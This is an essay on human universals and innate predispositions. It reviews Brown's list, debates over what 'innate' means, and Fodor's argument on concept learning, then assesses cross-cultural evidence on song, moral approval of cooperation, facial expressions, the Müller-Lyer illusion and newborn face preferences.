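# Human universals and innate predispositions: what they show about pre-programmed concepts, and whether evolved priors can be built into AI

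## What is a human universal, and what would make one innate?

A human universal is a feature of behaviour, mind, language or society found among all peoples on record. Standard examples are language, music, gossip, body adornment and kinship terms. Anthropologists have collected such features since the nineteenth century, and psychologists and linguists have looked to them for clues about what all human minds have in common. An innate predisposition is an inherited rather than learned tendency to attend to, want, fear or easily learn something. Some universals are innate, but a thing can also become widespread by passing from one people to another, as dogs did to nearly every society. Writers often confuse the two ideas because a trait found everywhere looks like one that people are born with.

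### Brown's list

The modern discussion starts with *Human Universals*, a 1991 book by Donald Brown, an anthropologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. For much of the twentieth century anthropologists had concentrated on how societies differ, and in some of their best-known studies they claimed to have refuted particular universals. In the early 1980s fieldworkers overturned several of those refutations. In *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, a later essay reflecting on the book, Brown names Ekkehart Malotki, who refuted the claim that the Hopi lack a sense of time, and Derek Freeman, who rejected Margaret Mead's report that Samoan adolescents were free of stress. Brown had been a relativist himself, and took up the subject partly because he had lost a bet with a colleague, Donald Symons, about universal sex differences in sexual behaviour.

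The chapter that made the book famous was an imaginary ethnography of the "Universal People", who have every trait that all peoples share. Most readers know it as the bare alphabetical list that Brown (2002) compiled in *Human Universals* for Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate*. Its hundreds of entries include thumb sucking, government, the spear, hope, attempts to control the weather, husbands who are on average older than their wives, and "snakes, wariness around". They also include the Oedipus complex, though Brown has since written that he would rethink it. Some entries describe persons, some institutions or artefacts, and some averages, so the list cannot support any single conclusion about human nature.

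Brown's later essay, *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004), sorts universals by how strictly they hold. An absolute universal has no known exception. A near-universal has a few. Making fire and keeping dogs are near-universals, because there are good reports of a very few peoples who used fire without knowing how to make it, or who kept no dogs. Lullabies also belong here, since the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost them. An implicational universal, which Brown calls conditional, has the form "if a society has X, it also has Y". For example, if a culture prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, it prefers the right. The rule is universal, though the behaviour may be missing in many places. Brown compares this with calluses, which many people don't have even though everybody's skin thickens under steady friction.

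A statistical universal is a weaker kind of universal, a trait that recurs in unrelated societies more often than chance would produce, though many societies may lack it. For example, the word for the pupil of the eye also means a little person in a surprisingly large number of unrelated languages. Finally, a universal pool is a limited set of options from which every society draws. Each language takes its speech sounds from a finite stock, and a small set of contrasts, such as sex and generation, accounts for the differences between kinship vocabularies in all or nearly all societies.

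Brown's remark that many universals have "a collective rather than individual referent" matters more for questions about the mind than his whole classification. All societies have music and dance, but not every person dances or makes music, so these are collective universals. Individual universals hold of every typically developing person, sometimes only within one sex or age range. For example, everyone above infancy gestures, and everyone uses notions such as "not", "and" and "part of". An ethnographer can record music as present in a village of five hundred because a few people sing, but that record is poor evidence about what is in the other villagers' minds.

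Brown also separates what people do from what they have an idea of. Every people has a language with grammar, but not all have the idea of grammar, and he thinks universals that people consciously represent are probably much rarer. A search for pre-programmed concepts therefore can't assume that a universal behaviour comes with a universal concept of it.

### Where universals come from

Brown traces most, if not all, universals to three causes. One is the diffusion of ancient and useful inventions. The earliest human populations seem to have made tools, used fire and cooked, and they took these practices wherever they settled. Dogs spread between peoples in much the same way, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats them as a clear case of diffusion.

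Universals can also arise because cultures reflect physical facts. The pupil of the eye is named for the small reflection of themselves that people see when they look closely into someone else's eye. Customs that favour the right hand probably reflect the observation that most people in every society are right-handed. Kinship terms everywhere correspond to the relationships that sexual reproduction creates, with local additions and omissions. The remaining cause Brown gives is the evolved human mind.

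The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds convergent cultural evolution to this list. Over generations, separate societies can arrive at the same practice without borrowing it, because their members face similar problems and learn from one another in similar ways. Writing is not universal, but it illustrates the process because people in Mesopotamia and Mesoamerica invented it independently. The mind plays a part in convergence, but it need not contain anything that resembles the resulting practice.

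Universality alone does not show that a trait is innate. Brown reasons that if a trait never varies between societies, its cause must be something people carry with them everywhere, such as human nature. But people everywhere also have fire and can see their reflections in each other's eyes, so a universal trait could have other causes. Researchers need further evidence to work out how such a trait arose. For music, they are still struggling to separate the contribution of biology from that of cultural transmission, the passing of behaviour from person to person by teaching, imitation or other social learning.

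A trait that varies between societies may still rest on something everybody inherits, so variation doesn't show that a trait isn't innate. Biologists call the range of outcomes that one genotype can produce in different environments its reaction norm, and this range can be wide. For instance, the severity of sexual jealousy differs a good deal between societies, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that part of this variation seems to follow differences in how much fathers invest in their children and how certain they can be of paternity.

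### Why societies are not independent data points

No one can know the conditions in all societies, so every claim of universality rests on a sample. Brown concedes that most of this sampling has not been rigorous, and that the reports come from different observers, sometimes decades apart, and vary in precision.

A deeper difficulty is Galton's problem, named after Francis Galton, who raised it in the late 1880s against an early attempt to compare customs statistically. Societies borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors. Suppose that sixty societies all have some custom, and that fifty of them inherited it from one parent society. A researcher who counts sixty cases has at most eleven independent ones. Researchers cannot establish a statistical universal unless they correct for this, because the trait must recur in unrelated societies more often than chance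 would predict.

Anthropologists have responded by drawing up standard samples that spread their cases across regions and cultural traditions. The best known is the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 societies, which George Murdock and Douglas White published in 1969. Raoul Naroll's Probability Sample File of 1967 has 60. Such samples reduce the double counting of closely related societies but do not eliminate it, because the groups are still not completely independent, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. A sample small enough to work with also leaves out much of human diversity.

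No sample of societies can rule out a common origin for an absolute universal. If the earliest human populations already had fire, all later societies with fire may have inherited it from a single origin, and 186 of them would be no better than one as evidence that people would invent it afresh. This limits a shortcut that Brown recommends, which is to compare just two very different societies. His example is *First Contact*, a documentary with footage that Australian prospectors took in the 1930s when they entered an isolated highland valley in New Guinea. The prospectors and the highlanders had a lot in common that would be difficult to attribute to recent borrowing, but common inheritance from a much older culture is harder to rule out.

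### What "innate" means

Scientists have never agreed on a definition of "innate". They mostly use the word to mean one or more of four things: that a trait is unlearned, that it develops reliably in a wide range of environments, that it is typical of the species, or that it is an adaptation, meaning that natural selection spread it because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce.

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), at first grouped several of these together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they took an innate behaviour to be constant in form, typical of the species, and able to develop fully in an animal that had grown up alone and never practised it. Their main tool was the deprivation experiment. For example, an experimenter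 raises a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own kind, then listens to what it sings the following spring. If it sings its species' song, the song counts as innate.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953. He argued that a deprivation experiment shows only that the bird can do without whatever the experimenter took away, not that it can do without experience altogether. Mameli and Bateson, in *Innateness and the sciences*, describe Gilbert Gottlieb's finding that mallard ducklings recognise the adult call of their species better if they have heard the calls they make themselves inside the egg, even though those calls differ from the adult one in many ways. An experimenter who had removed only the parents would have missed this. Tinbergen accepted Lehrman's criticism and by 1963 thought the label "innate" did harm. Lorenz kept the label but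 redefined it, so that a trait was innate to the extent that the information fitting it to its environment came from the genome. An ostrich's calluses, which are in the right places from birth, are innate in this sense, whereas a labourer's form where the work rubs.

Matteo Mameli, a philosopher, and Patrick Bateson, a biologist, later examined 26 candidate definitions and found problems with all of them. No trait is innate if "innate" means produced by genes alone, but every trait is if it only means influenced by genes. Defining innate traits as highly heritable ones also fails. Broad heritability is the variance in a trait due to genetic differences (V<sub>G</sub>) divided by the trait's total variance in a population (V<sub>P</sub>). If everyone in a population has two legs except a few people who lost one in accidents, none of the variation is genetic. The heritability of having two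 legs is therefore zero, even though the trait seems clearly innate.

Mameli and Bateson judged eight of the candidates scientifically useful. When they applied these eight to a set of cases, the results conflicted. The table gives the results for four of the eight.

| Trait | Evolved buffering protects its development | Evolved buffering keeps it fixed afterwards | Typical of the species | Adaptation through selection on genes |
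|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile in human infants | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fish-snatching in ospreys | To some extent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reproductive behaviour of queen bees | To some extent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Belief that water is a liquid | Not really | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Phenylketonuria, a genetic disease | No | No | No | No |

Young ospreys take a long time to learn to snatch fish from the surface, but the skill is typical of the species. If a mutation once made some ospreys inclined to learn it, and those birds left more offspring, then the skill is both a learned behaviour and a clear example of an adaptation. Phenylketonuria is the opposite case, because people would readily call this genetic disease innate, yet it fails all four tests.

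Mameli and Bateson object to assuming, without saying so, that a trait with one of these properties also has another, though they don't object to any of the properties individually. For example, an evolutionary psychologist might argue that a mental structure was useful in the Pleistocene and conclude that it develops reliably in everyone today. Whether the properties tend to occur together is an empirical question, which Mameli and Bateson propose to settle by counting how many of them each trait has. If most traits have nearly all or nearly none, the word "innate" refers to something real. If the counts are spread evenly, scientists should stop using the word. Nobody had done the count when they wrote, and philosophers have since argued both sides.

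People apparently find it hard to keep the different meanings of "innate" separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes surveys in which people read about birdsong that was fixed, or typical of the species, or useful to the bird. Each feature on its own made them more likely to call the song innate, though usefulness had a somewhat smaller effect than the others. Scientists answered much as laypeople did, although the sample of scientists was fairly small.

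For questions about the mind, it is reasonable to follow Carruthers, who uses "innate" in *Innateness in Mind* to mean simply "unlearned" and defines learning as any process that extracts information from input according to some set of rules. Universality, early appearance in infancy and a plausible evolutionary function are then evidence of innateness, strongest in combination, rather than part of its definition. This separates what a researcher observes from what the researcher wants to infer. Some cases are still difficult to classify, such as ducklings listening to themselves in the egg, and Carruthers admits that it is at present extremely hard to separate knowledge that matures from knowledge that a child learns. He also warns against equating "innate" with "unalterable", since people come to enjoy bitter tastes even though they are innately unpleasant.

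### Four things "pre-programmed" can mean

Defining "innate" still leaves open what exactly a person inherits. For example, even if the wariness around snakes in Brown's entry were both universal and unlearned in origin, very different inheritances could produce it.

The richest would be a full concept of a snake, a mental representation of a kind of animal that a person can use in thought and inference. Someone who has it can suppose there is a snake under the log without seeing one, take a shed skin as a sign that one was here, and wonder what snakes eat. The best-known candidate for an innate concept in this demanding sense is the more general concept of an object, a thing that persists when nobody perceives it. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* sets out the psychologist Susan Carey's view that infants have this concept innately.

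Much less would be enough to make people jump. They might inherit only a detector for a cue, a simple signal that stands in for something harder to recognise. A detector for long, thin, winding shapes would pick out most snakes, and it would also respond to a garden hose. One of Lorenz's famous examples was of this type. Male sticklebacks attack objects that are red underneath, which works because rival males have red bellies, and there is no need to credit the fish with the idea of a rival. (Later researchers have not replicated the classic experiment behind the example, as Mameli and Bateson note.)

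A drive is an urge towards some outcome, in this case keeping one's distance. It doesn't specify what to keep away from, so a detector or a learned concept has to supply the target. In *Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), William McDougall defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, to feel a particular emotion on noticing them, and to have an impulse to act. In the terms used here, that is a detector joined to a drive, without a concept.

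The inheritance might instead be a bias in learning. A child could start with no fear of snakes but acquire a lasting one after a single bad experience, or after seeing one frightened parent, while a dozen such experiences with flowers would not have the same effect. Adults everywhere would then be wary of snakes, even though each of them had learned to be. Animals offer clear examples of specialised learning. The indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, navigates by the stars, but it has to learn the night sky first. A bird that grows up in a planetarium with a false star map can stay disoriented permanently, and one that never sees the stars never learns to navigate. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, find this case ambiguous. The bird may acquire a new representation of north, or it may have had one all along and learn only where to find the star that marks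 it.

Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by surveying adults who are wary of snakes. They have to study first encounters with snakes, reactions to hoses and other decoys, and whether the person or animal draws any conclusions about snakes that are out of sight. Brown's entry supports a pre-programmed concept only if people inherit the full concept.

### Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

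Between 1975 and 2008, the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave several versions of an argument that implies nearly all concepts are innate, which would make this search unnecessary. Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct its core as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it covers and to test them against examples.
2. A learner can frame a hypothesis only with concepts that she already has.
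3. A primitive concept is one that is not built out of other concepts, so no combination of her other concepts expresses it.
4. Any hypothesis about a primitive concept must therefore contain that very concept. She already has it, and cannot be learning it.

Fodor's view can account for laboratory studies of concept learning, although they seem at first to refute it. In such a study, participants might discover that a "dax" is anything small or red. They already had the concepts SMALL, RED and OR, and learned only which combination the experimenter had in mind. A child could similarly assemble LIFT out of CAUSE, GO and UP. On his view, this sort of learning selects among thoughts that were available from the start. Rule and Piantadosi observe that the same holds for an artificial neural network, because its structure fixes the space of possible settings before training, and training picks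 one of them.

In 1981 Fodor added the empirical premise that attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms had nearly always failed. He concluded that most single-word concepts, notoriously including CARBURETOR, must be primitive and therefore innate. In his view, experience could "trigger" such a concept but could not teach it. By 2008 he thought the premise unnecessary. He argued that even GREEN OR TRIANGULAR cannot be learned, because anyone who tests the hypothesis that certain things are green or triangular is already using the concept.

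Many critics found the conclusion absurd. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated every future culture. That is surely right, but it does not show which step in the argument is wrong. Others tried to show how particular concepts could be new. Carey argued that children build number concepts by mapping the list of counting words onto representations of small sets. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis suggested that a child who meets an animal of unfamiliar shape sets up a new mental symbol for it, assuming that such animals share a hidden essence. They offered this as a sketch and regarded the problem as open.

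Rule and Piantadosi, two psychologists at Berkeley, challenge Fodor's assumption that a new primitive concept would let a mind express something it previously could not. Some computing systems are Turing-universal, meaning they can carry out every possible computation. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are among them, since people can master programming languages with this property. If concepts are computations, such a mind cannot gain expressive power, so acquiring a concept must mean something else.

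Actual minds also have limited memory, and because of this limit, learning does extend what a person can think. Suppose a person can combine at most five symbols at a time. She then cannot think a concept that takes six primitives. If she learns one new symbol for three of the primitives and another for the other three, the concept takes only two symbols, and she can think it.

Rule and Piantadosi next argue that a concept may contain no simpler concepts and still have parts, just as a character in a text file contains no smaller characters but consists of bits. This answers the 1981 version of Fodor's argument, because a learner could still assemble a concept that has no definition. They grant that it doesn't answer the 2008 version, and respond to that version by revising what it means to possess a concept. Fodor treated possession as all or nothing. On their account, a mind may be able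 in principle to express a concept but still have to pick it out from all the other computations it could perform. They regard this selection, which requires information, as learning.

The reply is persuasive, but people usually work through universal formalisms with pencil and paper, so their success is weaker evidence about the unaided mind than Rule and Piantadosi suggest. The point about bundling is more secure because it requires only that memory is limited, which nobody disputes. Even if Fodor were right, his conclusion would be of little use for understanding snake fear, because it makes SNAKE innate in the same sense as CARBURETOR, a concept that natural selection had no role in shaping.

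Today's nativists make a more modest claim. For Carruthers, and for Laurence and Margolis (2024), the main issue is whether people have many learning mechanisms that carry unlearned information about particular domains, such as language or other people's minds. Their empiricist opponents, among whom Carruthers counts Jesse Prinz, Kim Sterelny, Cecilia Heyes and Cameron Buckner, expect a few general mechanisms to account for most learning. Neither side believes in a completely blank slate, because nobody can learn without some unlearned ability to learn. Carey and her fellow psychologist Elizabeth Spelke think infants start with a few innate core systems (three on Carey's count, six on Spelke's) for such things as objects, agents and number, and learn a great deal that goes beyond them. Cain prefers this mixed position to both extremes.

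## Which behaviours are found in every society, and how well do the claims hold up?

Psychologists have often made claims about all people after studying only a few groups. *Global minds and local contexts*, an article on cultural psychology, cites a count in which 68% of the samples in psychology's most prominent journals came from the United States. When the count was repeated more than ten years later, the figure was 67%. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called such samples WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and argued that results from them often do not hold elsewhere.

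Some supposed universals have failed when researchers tested them in more societies. Psychologists had repeatedly found that personality in wealthy countries varies along five main dimensions, the "Big Five". In 2013 Michael Gurven and colleagues reported that personality varies along two main dimensions among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia. Western writers since Aristotle have assumed that people everywhere communicate best about what they see and hear, and less well about touch, taste and smell. In 2018 Asifa Majid and colleagues compared 20 languages and found no common ranking of the senses.

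Researchers can study people outside WEIRD societies by searching the ethnographic record, which covers hundreds of societies, or by running experiments in remote communities. But ethnographers wrote down only what interested them, and experimenters may build their own society's assumptions into a task. Both problems affect the best-known claims about universals.

### Song

In 1835 the poet Henry Wadsworth Longfellow called music "the universal language of mankind". Most music scholars have been sceptical, and the ethnomusicologist George List thought the only universal thing about music was that most people make it. Mehr, Singh and colleagues examined the question in *Universality and diversity in human song* (2019), using two large collections, one of written descriptions and one of recordings.

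The researchers began with an archive of ethnographies from 315 societies. The ethnographies described music in 309 of them, and documents outside the archive showed that the other six, including the Turkmen and the Hazara, also have music. The researchers then gathered 4,709 descriptions of singing from the 60 societies of the Probability Sample File, which were not chosen for their music. All 60 had songs with words.

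To compare societies, the researchers coded each description for details such as who was singing, who was listening and what else was going on. A statistical procedure reduced these details to three dimensions: how formal, how lively and how religious the occasion was. On each dimension, the variance within a typical society was about six times the variance between societies (5.6 times for formality, 6.4 for liveliness and 6.2 for religiosity). The Kanuri of West Africa had the least formal singing on average and the Akan the most religious, but a song of middling formality or religiosity would have seemed ordinary to either people. If music had begun as a single type of song, such as the lullaby, and only some societies had developed other types, many societies should lack part of the range, but none clearly did.

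The sixfold ratio has limited scope, because the three dimensions account for only 26.6% of the variation in the descriptions and concern the occasion rather than the sound. Songs sound different in different places. *Global musical diversity is largely independent of linguistic and genetic histories* compares 5,242 songs and finds that those of Sino-Tibetan speakers tend to be more ornamented and those of Atlantic-Congo speakers more regular in rhythm, although the two sets overlap.

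Mehr and colleagues also checked 20 proposals about what people use song for. An ethnographer who is interested in ritual will mention it often, so a raw count of songs at rituals would mislead. The researchers therefore compared passages about song with random passages from the same documents. Among the passages about song, 1,499 were indexed under dance, compared with about 431 expected. The difference was much smaller for infant care, with 63 passages compared with 44 expected. Two methods of identifying topics both supported 14 of the 20 associations, including those with healing, mourning and play, and only one method supported each of the other six.

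For the recordings, the researchers looked for one dance song, one healing song, one love song and one lullaby from each of 30 world regions, and found 118 of the 120. Nearly 30,000 visitors to a website then listened to songs from the collection and guessed which of the four types each one was. They were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. They did best on dance songs (54.4%) and barely beat chance on love songs (26.2%). A statistical model fitted to the songs of 29 regions correctly classified those of the remaining region 50.8% of the time, partly because dance songs are faster and more strongly accented than lullabies almost everywhere. How a song sounds is therefore related to what it is for, but only loosely. The website's listeners were mostly familiar with Western music, though *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography* cites later evidence that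 people can understand one another's music across cultures. The same article lists responses to music that vary, such as the preference for consonant over dissonant sounds.

The claim that people in every society sing is about as secure as a universal can be, but it is only a collective universal, and we can learn little about the mind from it. We could learn more from narrower claims, such as that people mostly sing in groups, but these hold less widely. *Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context* reports that group singing makes up about two-thirds of the material in each of two large collections. In one collection, however, a few societies with at least ten recorded songs had no group songs, so group singing is a statistical tendency. Mehr and colleagues suggest that all musical traditions draw on shared responses to sound, such as moving in time to a beat.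 That is plausible, but a collection of songs cannot show that every person has those responses.

### Moral approval of cooperation

The same trade-off applies to claims about morality. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and predicted that every society would approve of all of them.

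The researchers used the same 60 societies as the song study and collected 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs they had marked as relevant. The two sets of codes agreed only moderately, and poorly for fairness, so the coders settled their differences by discussion. This left 962 moral judgements, 961 of them favourable.

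| Behaviour | Example | Favourable passages | Societies with approval on record (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | Not stealing, at least from one's own group | 218 | 54 |
| Helping kin | Caring for a frail relative | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Going to war to defend it | 127 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favour | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | Obeying those of higher rank | 133 | 35 |
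| Being brave | Withstanding pain | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | Meeting in the middle over a border | 17 | 9 |

The only unfavourable judgement came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed he was not afraid of others. Seven other passages describe the Chuuk as approving of respect for property.

Curry and colleagues found an average of 4.4 of the seven values per society, and found approval of fairness in only nine of the 60 societies. They claim that no society disapproved of the behaviours, which makes the result an implicational universal, meaning that if a society judges one of the behaviours, it judges it favourably. The gaps may only reflect thin records, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the values. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work to a further 196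 societies by using a computer to count morally relevant words in the ethnographies. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences between regions and ways of making a living. A word count can cover far more text than human readers can, but it shows less precisely which behaviours each society approved of.

The near-perfect score is partly due to the coding rules. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and such phrases are already favourable. The categories are also very wide. "Reciprocity" covers both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so a society that demanded vengeance and one that preached forgiveness would both have counted as supporting it. Nearly all the societies respected property, but Curry and colleagues note that the societies differed considerably over who could own what, and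 that in some cases people could own other people. They concede that narrower categories would have been less common. They also had the impression that societies rank the values differently, with some putting family above the group and others the reverse, but they could not measure this.

Several commentators in the same issue doubted that cooperation explains all of morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, and asked what finding would count against the theory. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which in their view has nothing to do with cooperation and has caused great suffering. They also described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The harder worker thought it fairer to divide the money by effort, while the other player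 preferred equal shares. Curry and his co-authors replied that people moralise disgust only where it helps with some cooperative problem, such as preventing infection, but agreed that sexual morality still lacks a good explanation. I don't think they fully answered Bloom.

 A theory on which the Chuuk thief's daring is itself a form of cooperation is very hard to refute.

People might agree on which acts are wrong and still disagree about how to judge the person who commits them. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) presented stories about wrongdoing to people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones, and varied whether the wrongdoer had acted on purpose. Participants in every society took intentions and mitigating circumstances into account to some degree, but how much these mattered differed greatly between societies and between kinds of offence. *Are some cultures more mind-minded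 in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone.

People may understand intention and still give it little weight in moral judgement. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They believe that disaster follows even if the couple did not know they were related, that innocent people suffer for it, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet they also understand how intention affects blame, for incest as well as other offences. A researcher who asked only about the consequences of incest would have missed this. The capacity to consider intentions may well be universal, even though its use in moral judgement varies.

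### Facial expressions of emotion

In the late 1960s the psychologist Paul Ekman went to the highlands of New Guinea to find out whether people with little exposure to Western faces would see the same emotions in them as Americans do. He and Wallace Friesen (1971) tested 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people, choosing those who had seen no films and spoke neither English nor Pidgin. An adult heard a short story, for example about someone whose child had died and who felt very sad, and picked the matching face from three photographs. The Fore mostly picked the face that Ekman and Friesen expected, though adults did not reliably tell fear from surprise. Many psychologists took this as proof that a few basic emotions have the same facial expressions everywhere.

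However, participants could choose a photograph by elimination. If the three photographs show a smile, a scowl and a pout, someone who connects smiles with pleasure and scowls with fighting can match the pout to the dead child without seeing sadness in it. In 2017, Marissa DiGirolamo and James Russell got about half of their participants to agree on a made-up word, "tolen", as the name of the emotion in a face by letting them use up the other labels first. High agreement on a forced-choice test therefore doesn't show that people would have seen the same emotion unprompted.

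Maria Gendron and colleagues (2014) asked Himba people in north-western Namibia, and Americans for comparison, to sort photographs of posed faces into piles by emotion, without giving them a list of emotions. The Americans' piles roughly matched the expected categories, but the Himba's did not. The Himba also tended to describe a pile by what the people in it were doing, such as laughing or looking at something, rather than by what they felt. When the researchers supplied emotion words, both groups' piles came closer to the expected categories, though large differences remained.

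Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) found that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea consistently matched the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Westerners read as fear, to anger and threat. When asked to choose the face of someone making a threat, they chose the gasping face, while Spanish adolescents chose the scowl. This is stronger evidence against universal recognition of facial expressions than a low score would be, because people who were confused by the task would not have agreed on a different answer.

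In the largest study since then, Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to analyse when people make facial expressions in six million online videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of expression each went with particular contexts, such as weddings or fireworks, and that about 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions. However, the networks were trained on ratings by English speakers in India, and people who post videos online have seen many of each other's faces. The result is evidence that people tend to make similar faces in similar situations. It doesn't contradict the Himba and Trobriand findings, which concern what observers think a face means.

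We can safely say that people everywhere smile and make other facial expressions when something moves them. We would learn much more about inherited concepts if everyone also read the same six or so emotions from the same six or so expressions, but on present evidence they probably don't.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The argument over the Müller-Lyer illusion has gone the other way, since psychologists long cited it as varying with culture. The figure shows two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer.

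Marshall Segall and colleagues showed versions of the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies and published the results in the 1960s. Amir and Firestone (2025) describe the study in detail in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*. Participants saw 12 drawings, one at a time, and said which line was longer. The difference in length varied between drawings. The illusion was strong among students in Evanston, Illinois, and almost absent among the San of southern Africa. Segall's team also asked ethnographers about local landscapes and houses, and found that the illusion was stronger where people lived among right angles. They concluded that carpentered surroundings might teach people to see the illusion, because a person who grows up in rectangular rooms learns that splayed fins usually mark a far corner, and so sees the line as more distant and therefore longer. Henrich and his co-authors made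 the study their leading example in the 2010 paper on WEIRD samples and called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

Amir and Firestone think this is almost certainly wrong. Part of their case comes from animals. In one experiment, guppies learned that swimming to the longer of two lines earned them food. When the experimenters showed them the Müller-Lyer figure, with its equal lines, the fish chose the line that looks longer to people. Control tests ruled out a simple preference for the larger figure. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys, bearded dragons and flies are susceptible too. Exposure to carpentry might explain the result for the horses, which lived in a barn, but it is hard to explain the result for flies that way.

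The illusion also appears in figures with curves instead of straight fins, and in senses other than sight. Models based on the statistics of natural scenes reproduce it even when the scenes contain no buildings. People born blind experience it after surgeons restore their sight, although one well-known patient, whose case helped inspire the carpentry theory, largely did not.

The cross-cultural findings are less consistent than later accounts suggest. In the early 1900s, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found that the illusion was weaker among Murray Islanders, in the Torres Strait, than among the English, but every islander he tested experienced it. He later found it strongest among the Urális and Sholagas, who lived in the jungles of India, which is the opposite of what the carpentry theory predicts. Amir and Firestone argue that the later studies conflict with one another and that questionable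 research practices affected some of them.

Their evidence is strong against the claim that culture creates the illusion, but weaker against the claim that culture changes its strength. *Visual attention in 5-year-olds from three different cultures* reports a test of four illusions, including the Müller-Lyer. Averaged over all four, the misleading context distorted judgements in every group, but least among children in rural Cameroon (13.9%, compared with 20.1% for urban German children and 17.7% for urban Japanese children). The gap between groups did not differ reliably from one illusion to another.

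Susceptibility to the illusion is therefore probably an individual universal, though its strength may vary between societies. This claim is much narrower than "all societies have music", and more informative about the mind, because it concerns a specific process in each person's visual system. Researchers could support it only by testing individuals, and other species, one at a time. The illusion fails as an example of cultural variation, but that does little to weaken the general criticism of WEIRD samples, which Amir and Firestone themselves find mostly compelling.

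It also doesn't settle the matter for vision as a whole. Rural Namibian villagers differ greatly from city-dwellers in Britain and the United States on some other visual tests. One uses the café wall illusion, in which parallel lines between rows of staggered tiles appear to slope. Another tests the tendency to see a partly hidden shape as complete, which psychologists had assumed everyone shares.

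## What do infants and newborn animals know before they could have learned it?

Adults in every society have had years to learn, so psychologists investigate what people start with by testing infants, preferably in the first days of life, and newborn animals whose experience they can control. Neither can answer questions, so experimenters have to infer what they know from behavior, such as where a baby looks or which way a chick walks.

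### Three methods

Most research on what infants know relies on looking time. An experimenter shows a baby the same event repeatedly until she looks at it much less than she did at first, a decline psychologists call habituation, and then shows her something different. If she looks longer at the new event, she has noticed a difference, but the measure doesn't show which difference she noticed or what she made of it. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, analysed 76 looking-time experiments. Half used habituation and half repeated the first event a fixed number of times. A trial ended once the baby had looked away for a set time, typically two seconds. The babies were between 3 and 12 months old, so even the youngest had already seen many events they could have learned from.

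Researchers often test newborns with preferential tracking. They move a pattern slowly sideways in front of the baby and measure how far her eyes and head turn to follow it. This works within minutes of birth, when she has had little chance to learn. But it shows only that one pattern attracts her more than another, so the interpretation depends heavily on which patterns the researchers compare.

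Controlled rearing is the modern form of the deprivation experiment, in which researchers raise an animal without some kind of experience. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people and animals come to see moving shapes as alive, points out that nobody can keep a human baby from learning in her first days, whereas a chick can be kept in total darkness from hatching until the test. If the chick succeeds, Lehrman's warning still applies, since the chick may have learned something in the egg. Failure is harder to interpret, because the animal may never have had the ability or may have had it at birth and lost it through disuse.

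### Newborns and faces

Within hours of birth, babies follow a schematic face (two dark blobs above a third) further than they follow the same blobs scrambled or upside down. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on animals that can move about soon after birth, describes this result and a similar one in newly hatched chicks.

In 1991 Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed two mechanisms, which they named Conspec and Conlern. Conspec is a crude inborn detector for the arrangement of a face, and it makes the baby look at faces. Conlern is a general learning system in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and it becomes specialised for faces because Conspec keeps the baby looking at them. The baby doesn't need to know what a face is, because in her surroundings things with two dark blobs above a third are nearly always people.

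The theory also accounts for a change in which faces attract babies. They gradually lose their preference for a still, schematic face during the first months, and by five months they are more attracted to moving faces with finer detail (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024, *Face detection mechanisms*). Johnson and Morton took this to mean that Conlern had replaced Conspec. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a later version of the theory, in which Conspec lies beneath the cortex, responds to coarse, blurred patterns and stays active throughout life.

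Some psychologists doubt that newborns have a face detector. The part of the retina that sees the upper half of the visual field has more receptors, so a pattern with more in its upper half may be easier to see. *Face Processing in Early Development* cites an experiment in which newborns preferred such top-heavy patterns whether or not they looked like faces. On this view, a face attracts newborns because it is top-heavy, with two eyes above one mouth.

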